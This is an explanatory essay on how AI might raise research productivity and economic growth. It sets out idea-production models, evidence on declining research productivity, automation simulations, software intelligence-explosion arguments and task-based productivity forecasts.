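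Real robots would add less than this because they are expensive, break down, and can't make cells grow faster. But they can work through the night, and they may repeat a procedure more consistently than a tired person. This would be especially useful for experiments with many similar steps, such as testing thousands of molecules on the same bacterium.

Evidence that organisations rearrange work around AI comes mainly from other kinds of business. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. This suggests that early studies could underestimate the eventual gains, because most of them give people a new tool without changing anything else. However, office work is usually easier to reorganise than a clinical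 trial.

Change could also come suddenly. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), the economist Alex Imas and his co-authors distinguish AI that can do individual tasks well from AI that can coordinate work within a firm. They expect better performance on tasks to change wages and prices gradually, but think better coordination could bring abrupt changes once it passes a critical point. If research works the same way, a laboratory might gain little from separate AI tools and then much more from agents that can manage a whole project.

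So far, scientists report that bottlenecks are shifting to physical experiments and validation as AI speeds up computer-based work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in Google's *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI's output.

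A backlog of hypotheses can help a laboratory choose better ones to test, but only if a person or an AI system can tell which ones are better. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which could mean that some laboratories are using AI to fill their experimental schedules with ideas that are likely to work but would teach them less.

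## How research productivity affects long-run growth

If AI makes researchers twice as productive after allowing for bottlenecks, technology improves twice as fast, at least at first. How long the faster growth lasts depends mainly on whether each advance makes the next one harder.

### The growth equation

Economists describe this with an idea production function, an equation that turns research inputs and existing knowledge into new knowledge. A common version is:

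growth = R × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, growth is its yearly percentage increase, and S is the number of researchers. R is the part of research productivity that better tools such as AI can raise.

λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, for instance because several teams chase the same discovery.

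β (beta) measures how much harder growth becomes as technology advances. Suppose a team of engineers can raise an engine's power from 100 to 101 horsepower in a year, a gain of 1%. If β is 0, the same team can still add 1% a year once the engine reaches 200 horsepower. If β is 1, it can still add one horsepower, but that is now only 0.5%. If β is 3, it can add only a quarter of a horsepower.

Some economists instead use φ (phi), which equals 1 − β. It describes how existing knowledge affects the absolute size of the next improvement, rather than its percentage size. A β of 3 is the same as a φ of −2.

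### Romer's model and Charles Jones's

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, which helped win him a Nobel Prize, β is 0 and λ is 1. The growth rate is then R × S, so a fixed number of researchers can keep the economy growing at the same rate forever. Their problems may get harder, but they can draw on everything earlier researchers discovered, and the two effects cancel out. If AI doubles R in this model, the growth rate doubles permanently.

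The economist Charles Jones thinks β is above 0. (Benjamin Jones, whose model of bottlenecks appeared earlier, is a different economist, though the two have written together.) Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that US income per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years. The number of researchers has risen enormously in that time, so in Romer's model growth should have risen too. With β above 0, steady growth requires more and more researchers:

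long-run growth = λ × growth in the number of researchers ÷ β

R does not appear in this formula. A one-time rise in R speeds up growth for a while and leaves technology permanently more advanced, but growth eventually returns to its old rate.

### What a single doubling is worth

Charles Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1. Suppose technology grows by 1.5% a year, which requires research effort to grow by 4.5% a year, and AI then doubles R overnight. The table compares the results in the two models.

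| Years after R doubles | Growth if β is 3 | Technology above its old path if β is 3 | Technology above its old path if β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 11% | 16% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 17% | 35% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 24% | 112% |
| Very long run | 1.5% | 26% | No limit |

When β is 3, half of the extra growth is gone after about nine years. Technology is then 10% more advanced than it would have been, which makes further growth 1.33 times as hard (1.1³). Researchers who are twice as productive therefore make progress only 1.5 times as fast as before, so growth is 2.25%. The boost disappears once technology is 26% above its old path, because further growth is then twice as hard (1.26³ ≈ 2).

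That gain equals about 15 years of normal progress. Benjamin Jones thinks AI might have a smaller effect, making progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. A one-time change of that size would eventually leave technology 6% to 14% more advanced.

These results also depend on λ, which economists find hard to measure. If λ were 0.5, the same history of growth would imply a β of 1.5, and doubling R would eventually raise technology by 59%. But that larger gain applies only if AI makes each researcher more productive. If AI works more like extra researchers who duplicate one another's work, it raises S, and doubling S would still raise technology by only 26%.

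### If research productivity keeps rising

AI will probably keep improving. If R rises by 3% every year, the effect on growth is the same as adding 3 percentage points to the annual growth in the number of researchers. With β at 3, this raises long-run growth by one percentage point, from 1.5% to 2.5%. Growth rises gradually, with half of the increase arriving after about 13 years. The increase lasts only as long as R keeps rising, which at 3% a year means doubling about every 23 years.

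However, growth might not stay at 1.5% without AI. Charles Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only around 20% of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from more education, a larger share of people working in research, and fewer barriers keeping people from jobs they were good at. None of these changes can continue indefinitely, since people can't spend their whole lives in school and not everyone can be a researcher.

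If research effort slowed to 1% growth a year, long-run growth in the example would fall to about 0.3%. AI that raised R by 3% a year would bring it to 1.3%, still below 1.5%. AI could therefore help research a great deal without making growth faster than it is today. Charles Jones also suggests that growth could come from talented people who have had little chance to do research, such as many women and people in China and India.

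### Evidence that research productivity has fallen

The best-known evidence for a β above 0 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, so the estimate is how many researchers the money could hire.

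Since the 1930s, US research effort on this measure has risen 23-fold, while the growth rate of total factor productivity has fallen by more than 40%. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular products and firms, because new technologies might keep replacing those that run into limits. For example, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

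| What researchers were trying to improve | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | Not estimated |
| Sales of companies that do research | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

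The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting the relevant research. Cotton is the only case in the table where one method shows rising productivity.

Research productivity in medicine has not fallen steadily. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Discoveries in a field can therefore become easier before they become harder.

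Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have a much lower β. Chip companies expanded their research very quickly, so they used up the easier improvements quickly. To estimate β, Bloom and colleagues divided the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3.

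With a β of 0.2, doubling R would eventually multiply the number of transistors per chip by 32, compared with the 26% gain for overall technology in the earlier example. By speeding up research, AI could therefore greatly improve some products while raising average living standards much less.

Overall research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the US has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. If AI doubled research productivity once, the US could skip one of those doublings.

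### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than counting them directly, so anything that slows growth makes research look less productive. If plant breeders develop better seeds but farmers don't buy them, crop yields stagnate even though the research succeeded.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) instead uses patents as a measure of ideas. It links patents to Census records for almost all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, in order to study separately how well research produces patents and how well patents lead to growth.

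One study found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending had risen. When a firm raised its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% in the late 1970s and by 0.48% in the 2010s. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker did not weaken. But the growth that firms of all kinds had in common, after accounting for their patents, declined.

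A fall in patent quality doesn't seem to explain these results. Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, which are worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977.

Measured research productivity depends heavily on which firms are studied. Among publicly traded companies, ordinary patents per research dollar fell. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% to 12%, so studies that focus on manufacturing miss much of today's invention.

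But the two sides partly mean different things by an "idea". Bloom and colleagues mean something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, while Fort and colleagues mean a patent. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If each new patent improves technology by a smaller percentage than before, research could produce more patents per dollar even as growth became harder to achieve.

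The steady link between patents and growth does not rule this out, because Fort and colleagues measure the percentage growth in each firm's collection of patents. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more for 10% growth, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. If both firms then grow equally fast, each new patent adds less to the second firm's growth. The study is good evidence that researchers still invent things at a healthy rate, but weaker evidence that β is 0.

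Competition may partly explain why research can be profitable for firms but add little to economic growth. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, found that the returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that the results of that research also became obsolete faster. A firm can profit from a new product that mostly takes customers from a rival's slightly older one.

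Asterisk magazine puts more of the blame on markets. It cites evidence that less productive US firms have gained market share from more productive ones, which lowers average productivity even if every firm keeps improving. The cause is unclear. Large firms may be using their power to hold back competitors, or regulations may make it hard for new firms to grow.

The Economic Innovation Group, where Fort's co-author Goldschlag works, applies this argument to AI in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. It warns that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom if ideas spread slowly between firms, and suggests regulation and slower growth in the labour supply as other possible obstacles.

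Either explanation is a reason for caution about expecting AI to raise growth, because US research effort has already grown enormously without raising the growth rate. Which explanation is right matters more for policy. AI helps with the main problem if discoveries are getting harder, but if firms are failing to use good ideas, governments may get more growth from encouraging competition.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

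The examples so far have assumed that AI raises R, either once or repeatedly. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses three older inventions to show how AI might affect growth.

The light bulb was an ordinary innovation. It raised productivity by letting people see better and work more safely, but the extra growth ended once every workplace had it.

The dynamo, which generates electricity, was a general-purpose technology. Factories had run their machines from a central engine through belts. Electric motors let factories rearrange the machines, which made further improvements possible. The dynamo also kept improving, so it produced a series of overlapping light-bulb effects.

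The microscope was an invention in the method of invention, so it raised R in the growth equation. Baily and colleagues say that such inventions bring a sustained increase in productivity growth, but how long the increase lasts depends on β. In Romer's model, one better microscope raises growth permanently, while in Charles Jones's the effect fades unless microscopes keep improving. Long-run growth would therefore benefit most from a tool that is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and an invention in the method of invention, like the microscope, because it can raise R repeatedly.

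There is good evidence that generative AI keeps improving. Baily and colleagues report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Graphics chips have also improved, from 0.3 trillion calculations a second for a $349 chip in 2007 to 15.1 trillion for a $299 chip in 2024.

Generative AI could improve research by filling in missing parts of blurred images or incomplete datasets, analysing huge amounts of text, and helping researchers write. It could also help build "digital twins", computer copies of physical systems on which researchers can run some experiments.

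Baily and colleagues looked for evidence of this in patents, the use of Claude and what companies tell investors. The US patent office's index of AI patents rose by about 50% soon after 2018 and stayed at that level. Relative to their numbers, scientists use Claude nearly as heavily as people in computing jobs do. Since 2023, around 60 listed companies each quarter have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors.

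This evidence shows more about how much researchers use AI than about how much they gain from it. The patents mostly reflect research on AI, and the index had already risen before ChatGPT came out. Companies can also mention AI to investors without making discoveries any faster. The measured gains in software and AI research are better evidence that AI raises R, but they cover only part of research.

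Baily and colleagues add that machine learning and other information technology already contribute to growth, and that their effect may be fading. Generative AI would have to replace that contribution before growth could rise above its recent rate.

### Could ordinary work matter more?

AI may raise output more through ordinary work than through research, as Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued in 2025. From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. Official statistics attribute only 0.2 percentage points of this to research that private firms paid for. Epoch AI adds another 0.2 points for public research, which brings research to about 20% of the total. About half of the growth came from workers having more equipment and other capital, and the remainder came from other sources, such as better management and learning on the job.

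Epoch AI also compares the effects of more labour and more research on output. A 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% increase in research raises it only about a fifth as much, or half as much using Bloom and colleagues' figures. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more ordinary work than research for AI to do.

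*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a "big-if-true claim", because many people expect AI research to take off first and industry to follow. There are also good reasons to think 20% understates the importance of research.

New technology is often why firms buy more equipment, so research also raises growth indirectly, through investment. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes a standard model in which long-run growth in output per person equals technological growth divided by one minus capital's share of income. With a capital share of 40%, research that directly adds 0.4 percentage points to growth adds about 0.7 points once firms have invested in response, or 35% of the 1.9% growth rate. The US also benefits from research in other countries, which a calculation based on American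 research spending can easily miss.

Epoch AI doubts that research is the main source of productivity growth, even if the statistics miss some of its benefits. But its figures suggest that an extra worker may be more valuable in research than in ordinary work. Suppose an economy has 2,000 ordinary workers and 100 researchers, and gets one AI system that can do either job as well as a person. Using it for ordinary work raises labour by 0.05% and output by 0.03%. Using it for research raises research effort by 1% and eventually raises output by 0.12% to 0.3%, four to ten times as much.

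This is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion. Research could be the best use of the first AI workers, while most of the total value still comes from ordinary work because there is so much more of it. A company may also choose ordinary work because the company keeps more of the profits from it, whereas many of the benefits of research go to other people.

Epoch AI's other main argument is that research is hard to automate fully. It listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six through abstract reasoning alone. The other eight required abilities such as handling samples, using equipment or managing a long project. By the time AI can do all of this, Epoch AI expects it to have taken over many ordinary jobs too.

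That still seems plausible for laboratory science. But AI settled famous problems in mathematics in 2026 while people still did most ordinary work, so it may automate at least some kinds of research before most ordinary work. Epoch AI also doubts that AI could speed up its own development enough to change this conclusion.

### A small change in growth over 150 years

Even if most of AI's value comes from ordinary work for decades, a lasting increase in growth could eventually matter more. Suppose income per person would grow by 1.8% a year without AI and by 2.6% with it. After 150 years, income would be 14.5 times its starting level without AI and 47 times with it, so AI would have made people more than three times as rich.

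With β at 3, sustaining those extra 0.8 percentage points would require R to keep rising by about 2.4% a year, a 35-fold increase over 150 years. A one-time 44% rise in R would also raise growth from 1.8% to 2.6% at first, but it would eventually leave people only about 13% richer than they would otherwise have been.

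## Whether automating research could make growth accelerate

Better AI makes researchers more productive, and research also improves AI. If AI could do much of the research itself, each advance in technology would help produce the next. Growth might then keep speeding up, instead of getting a single boost that fades.

### How the loop works

Better technology raises output and makes AI cheaper and more capable. People can spend some of the extra output on running more AI systems that do research. Their research improves technology further, and the cycle repeats.

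Loops like this are common and don't always make growth accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. For growth to accelerate, the loop has to outrun the rising difficulty of ideas, which β measures in the growth equation. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by k%. Growth accelerates if:

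λ × k > β

Here λ again allows for duplicated work. The table shows an economy in which technology initially grows by 2% a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.

| Extra research effort from 1% better technology (k) | Growth once technology has doubled |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 2% |
| 4% | 4% |

With human researchers, k is close to 0. A richer economy spends more on research, but researchers' pay rises too, so the number of researchers stays about the same. AI could raise k because AI work gets cheaper as technology improves. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money: growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

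When k is 4, the growth rate doubles every time technology does. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second takes 12.5 and the third takes about six. In the model, technology becomes infinite after 50 years, which economists call a singularity, or explosive growth. In practice, growth would accelerate until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or materials, stopped it.

### What the last human tasks do to growth

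Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which has been going on for at least 200 years. They combine this with the economist William Baumol's observation that fast-improving industries, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP. Growth then depends more and more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Research can eventually stop speeding up if AI does only some of the steps. Suppose a project has ten equally long steps, and AI does nine of them and gets twice as fast every year. By Amdahl's law, the project can become at most ten times as fast, because the tenth step still takes as long as before. If AI did the tenth step as well, research would keep doubling in speed every year.

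In an intermediate case, if people's share of the work shrinks by 5% a year but never disappears, research eventually speeds up by about 5% a year. Aghion and colleagues similarly show that an economy can grow at a steady rate even when the production of goods and services is almost fully automated. Explosive growth is possible in their framework if AI fully automates both research and production.

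AI could also slow growth. If some research steps still need humans, and AI makes it easier for rivals to take an inventor's customers, companies have less reason to pay for human research.

Automating production may matter more for growth than automating research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics literature on AI that can do essentially all work, and concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

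### Research that relies more on capital

Growth can also rise without full automation if research comes to rely more on capital, such as computers and robots. A country can double its stock of computers much faster than its supply of trained scientists.

In *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson estimated how much of the progress on two computer-vision tasks came from people and how much from computing power. They found that AI research was notably more capital-intensive than traditional research, so they expect wider use of AI in research to speed up technological change.

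Automating research could speed up technological progress considerably without causing explosive growth. In a hypothetical example, research capital grows by 6% a year and the number of researchers by 2%. If automation raises capital's share of research effort from one third to two thirds, growth in total effort rises from 3.3% to 4.7% a year. With β at 3 and λ at 1, long-run technological growth then rises from 1.1% to 1.6% a year, and the extra output can pay for still more capital.

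Computer vision is a favourable case, though, because its experiments run entirely on chips.

### How much past growth came from automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), is the most detailed attempt to quantify the whole loop. They first measured past automation, using ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks that each industry has needed since 1950 and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. In private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

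In the model, a company hands a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve much faster than people do. In private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If companies had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

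These figures rely heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation happened half as fast as it estimated, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The share of growth that came from automation is also unsettled. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts it at around half, and according to the March version of the paper, its numbers may change.

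### Why infinite software would add only 2%

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if some tasks became free and instant while nothing else changed. The gain depends on how much of GDP those tasks account for, and on θ, the strength of the bottlenecks:

output relative to before = (1 ÷ (1 − share of GDP))^(−1/θ)

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so with θ at −1, infinite software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value equivalent to a θ of about −2.3, which means stronger bottlenecks and cuts the gain to less than 1%. They put the work that people could do remotely on a computer at a third of GDP. Even if AI did all of it, output would rise by just under a fifth with their value, or by half with θ at −1.

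This calculation is a useful correction to the idea that a very powerful technology must make a country very rich, but it covers only a one-time gain in producing today's goods. It leaves out the discoveries researchers might make with unlimited software, which could keep the loop going.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti account for discoveries by simulating an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. One scenario continues the historical trends in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

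| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve as they have in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly productivity gain relative to people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
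| Strength of the loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The last row shows λ × k ÷ β, and growth explodes if this value is above 1. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and β at 3. In the slower scenario, a 1% increase in the stock of ideas eventually raises output per person by about 2.9%, which is almost enough to offset the greater difficulty of further research. In the faster scenario, the same increase raises output per person by about 6.2%.

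Even with a loop strength of 0.95, population growth of 1% a year eventually produces economic growth of 19% a year, but the economy takes so long to reach that rate that incomes are only 13% above trend in 2060.

Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that always need people. If it is 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes even in the slower scenario. But in that scenario, the two growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so knowing exactly which jobs will always need people would barely help predict growth this century.

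Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes. In Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the faster scenario has become more dramatic, with growth reaching 13% by 2040, while the slower one has barely changed.

### Objections to the slow path

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that an economist ten years ago would have recognised almost everything about AI in the model. He was responding to an earlier version, in which people were 4% richer by 2040 and growth exploded some time after 2100.

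Coey's most important objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves every task at once. In practice, companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, because fixing those is worth the most. This is reasonable, but companies already had this incentive in the past, so the data since 1950 should include some of the effect of targeting bottlenecks. Growth would be faster than in the model only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to fix than they used to be.

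Another objection is that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. Research in the model also uses the same mix of tasks as production, so AI can't automate research before production. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that it can, at least in some fields. Coey adds that AI may change λ and β by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. He accepts that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

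Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones and Tonetti's view of the pace of automation. The writer expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because robots should match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

Bayesian Investor also argues that the strength of the bottlenecks stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. This is largely right within Jones and Tonetti's model. When machines do every essential task, even the slowest task improves at the pace of machines, so people's slower improvement no longer limits output. Other limits, such as energy, would remain.

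The main disagreement is therefore about how soon machines could do everything essential. Bayesian Investor cites evidence that AI can complete increasingly long computer tasks, but the claim that this will extend to physical work is the weakest part of the argument. Jones's slides cite self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known driverless car race in 2005. Jones also argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

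Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario answers some of the criticism by showing that their model can produce explosive growth within decades. The scenario still assumes that AI will improve other machines no faster than the computer industry has improved computers.

### When one field's progress helps another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more dramatic conclusion. In its model, progress in one research sector, such as software or hardware, makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

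Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can do so when they are linked. In an invented example, each 1% improvement in software enables enough extra research to improve software by a further 0.7%. That leads to further gains of 0.49%, then 0.34%, and the effect dies out. Chips have a loop of the same strength. Now suppose that each 1% improvement in either field also improves the other by 0.4%. If both improve by 1%, each then improves by 1.1% (0.7% plus 0.4%), then by 1.21%, and progress accelerates.

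Davidson and colleagues find that growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

That last condition brings the model closer to Jones and Tonetti's than the headline results suggest. In both models, growth can explode despite bottlenecks, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues base that pace on recent AI, while Jones and Tonetti base it on decades of data about the wider economy. Fully automating software research, which nobody has done yet, is also a much smaller step than automating the whole economy.

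Economists have little direct evidence on how strong the combined loop is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the condition for acceleration, with economic feedback included, as future research.

### Whether AI software can improve itself on existing computers

AI research is a special case because its feedback loop could run very fast. Better algorithms let the same computers run more automated researchers, and those researchers could find better algorithms without waiting for new factories or machines. If progress kept accelerating this way, the result would be a "software intelligence explosion".

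When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run about twice as many AI researchers, so k is roughly 1. Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this from past data:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

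An r above 1 means that efficiency has grown faster than the effort needed to improve it.

| r | Time for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% less than the one before |
| 1 | The same as the one before |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the one before |

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles, is probably above 1. If so, AI that fully automated its own development could produce dramatically better AI within months, even with fixed computing power. Forethought is less confident in *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration.

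### The case that computing power will hold AI research back

The main reason for doubt is that AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which both matter:

software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With fixed computing power, a hundred times as much labour, including AI researchers, makes progress only about 13 times as fast (100^0.55). The loop multiplies labour but not computing power, so it is weaker than r suggests. If r was estimated from a period when both grew, it would have to be above 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55) for progress to accelerate on existing computers.

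This is a serious problem for Forethought's estimate, which measures research effort by the number of human researchers and so may attribute to them some progress that came from having more computers. But better algorithms could ease the limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. The exponents are also assumptions, so the true bottleneck could be weaker or stronger.

Some algorithms also work much better when developers train larger models. Davidson gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If a company discovers the technique and then scales up its computing power, it will measure a gain that it could not have achieved on its old computers, so estimates of r from such data are too high.

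Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, before their computing power has grown much. In another invented example, computing power triples in the year between models, and correcting the error cuts the measured gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. That would lower r by about a quarter, which could matter if r is only slightly above 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

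Adding researchers also doesn't always speed up research, even with enough computers. If the result of a four-week training run determines what to try next, a million AI researchers still have to wait four weeks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits could delay an explosion that the usual comparison of growth rates would predict.

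### What AI companies' experience suggests

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence for both sides of this question. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the best in the world. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

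This suggests that AI can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The better algorithms may have come from having more computers for experiments, in which case they don't show what AI researchers could achieve if the supply of computers stopped growing.

The measured speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show that the loop will keep accelerating, because AI can double the speed of research once even if r is below 1. Mowshowitz (2026) does report, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR has seen no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra points out that simply extrapolating the speed-up would lead to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the speed-up compounds.

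Tadepalli also questions how much of that speed-up came from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and he calculates that allowing for the extra computing power reduces AI's share from METR's 80% to less than half. He bases this on what a company would sensibly do rather than on records of what Anthropic bought.

Restricting computing power might delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift computing power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

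AI could also help supply more computing power. Forethought gives about a 65% chance that improvements in chip technology alone could sustain acceleration, and about 80% for producing more chips. These loops would probably be slower than the software loop because companies have to build factories and power supplies. They would also involve much more physical work, so the economy would start to hit the bottlenecks in Jones and Tonetti's model.

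## Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, and the record so far

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity leave out these feedback loops. Economists usually start from exposure scores like those of Eloundou and colleagues, then estimate how much AI could lower the cost of the work people already do.

### From exposed tasks to a growth forecast

The usual formula is:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

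It relies on Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings on one activity add up across the economy. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.1% more productive. The formula includes labour's share because AI saves people's time but doesn't reduce the equipment and buildings they use.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, estimated a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same formula with different numbers and got a gain ten times as large. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

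| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed, by value | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

In Acemoglu's calculation, AI changes 4.6% of the economy's work (20% × 23%). It saves 27% of the labour cost of that work, or about 14% of its total cost. Saving about 14% on 4.6% of the economy raises productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

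Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is three times as large as Acemoglu's, which makes more difference than any other input. The weakest number in the table is probably Acemoglu's 23%, the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, it comes from a computer vision study, which estimated how many of the visual tasks that AI could do would be profitable to automate within ten years. A company that automates visual inspection often needs a system built for that one job, whereas it can use the same language model for thousands of tasks. The profitable share should therefore be higher for language models, although nobody has measured it well.

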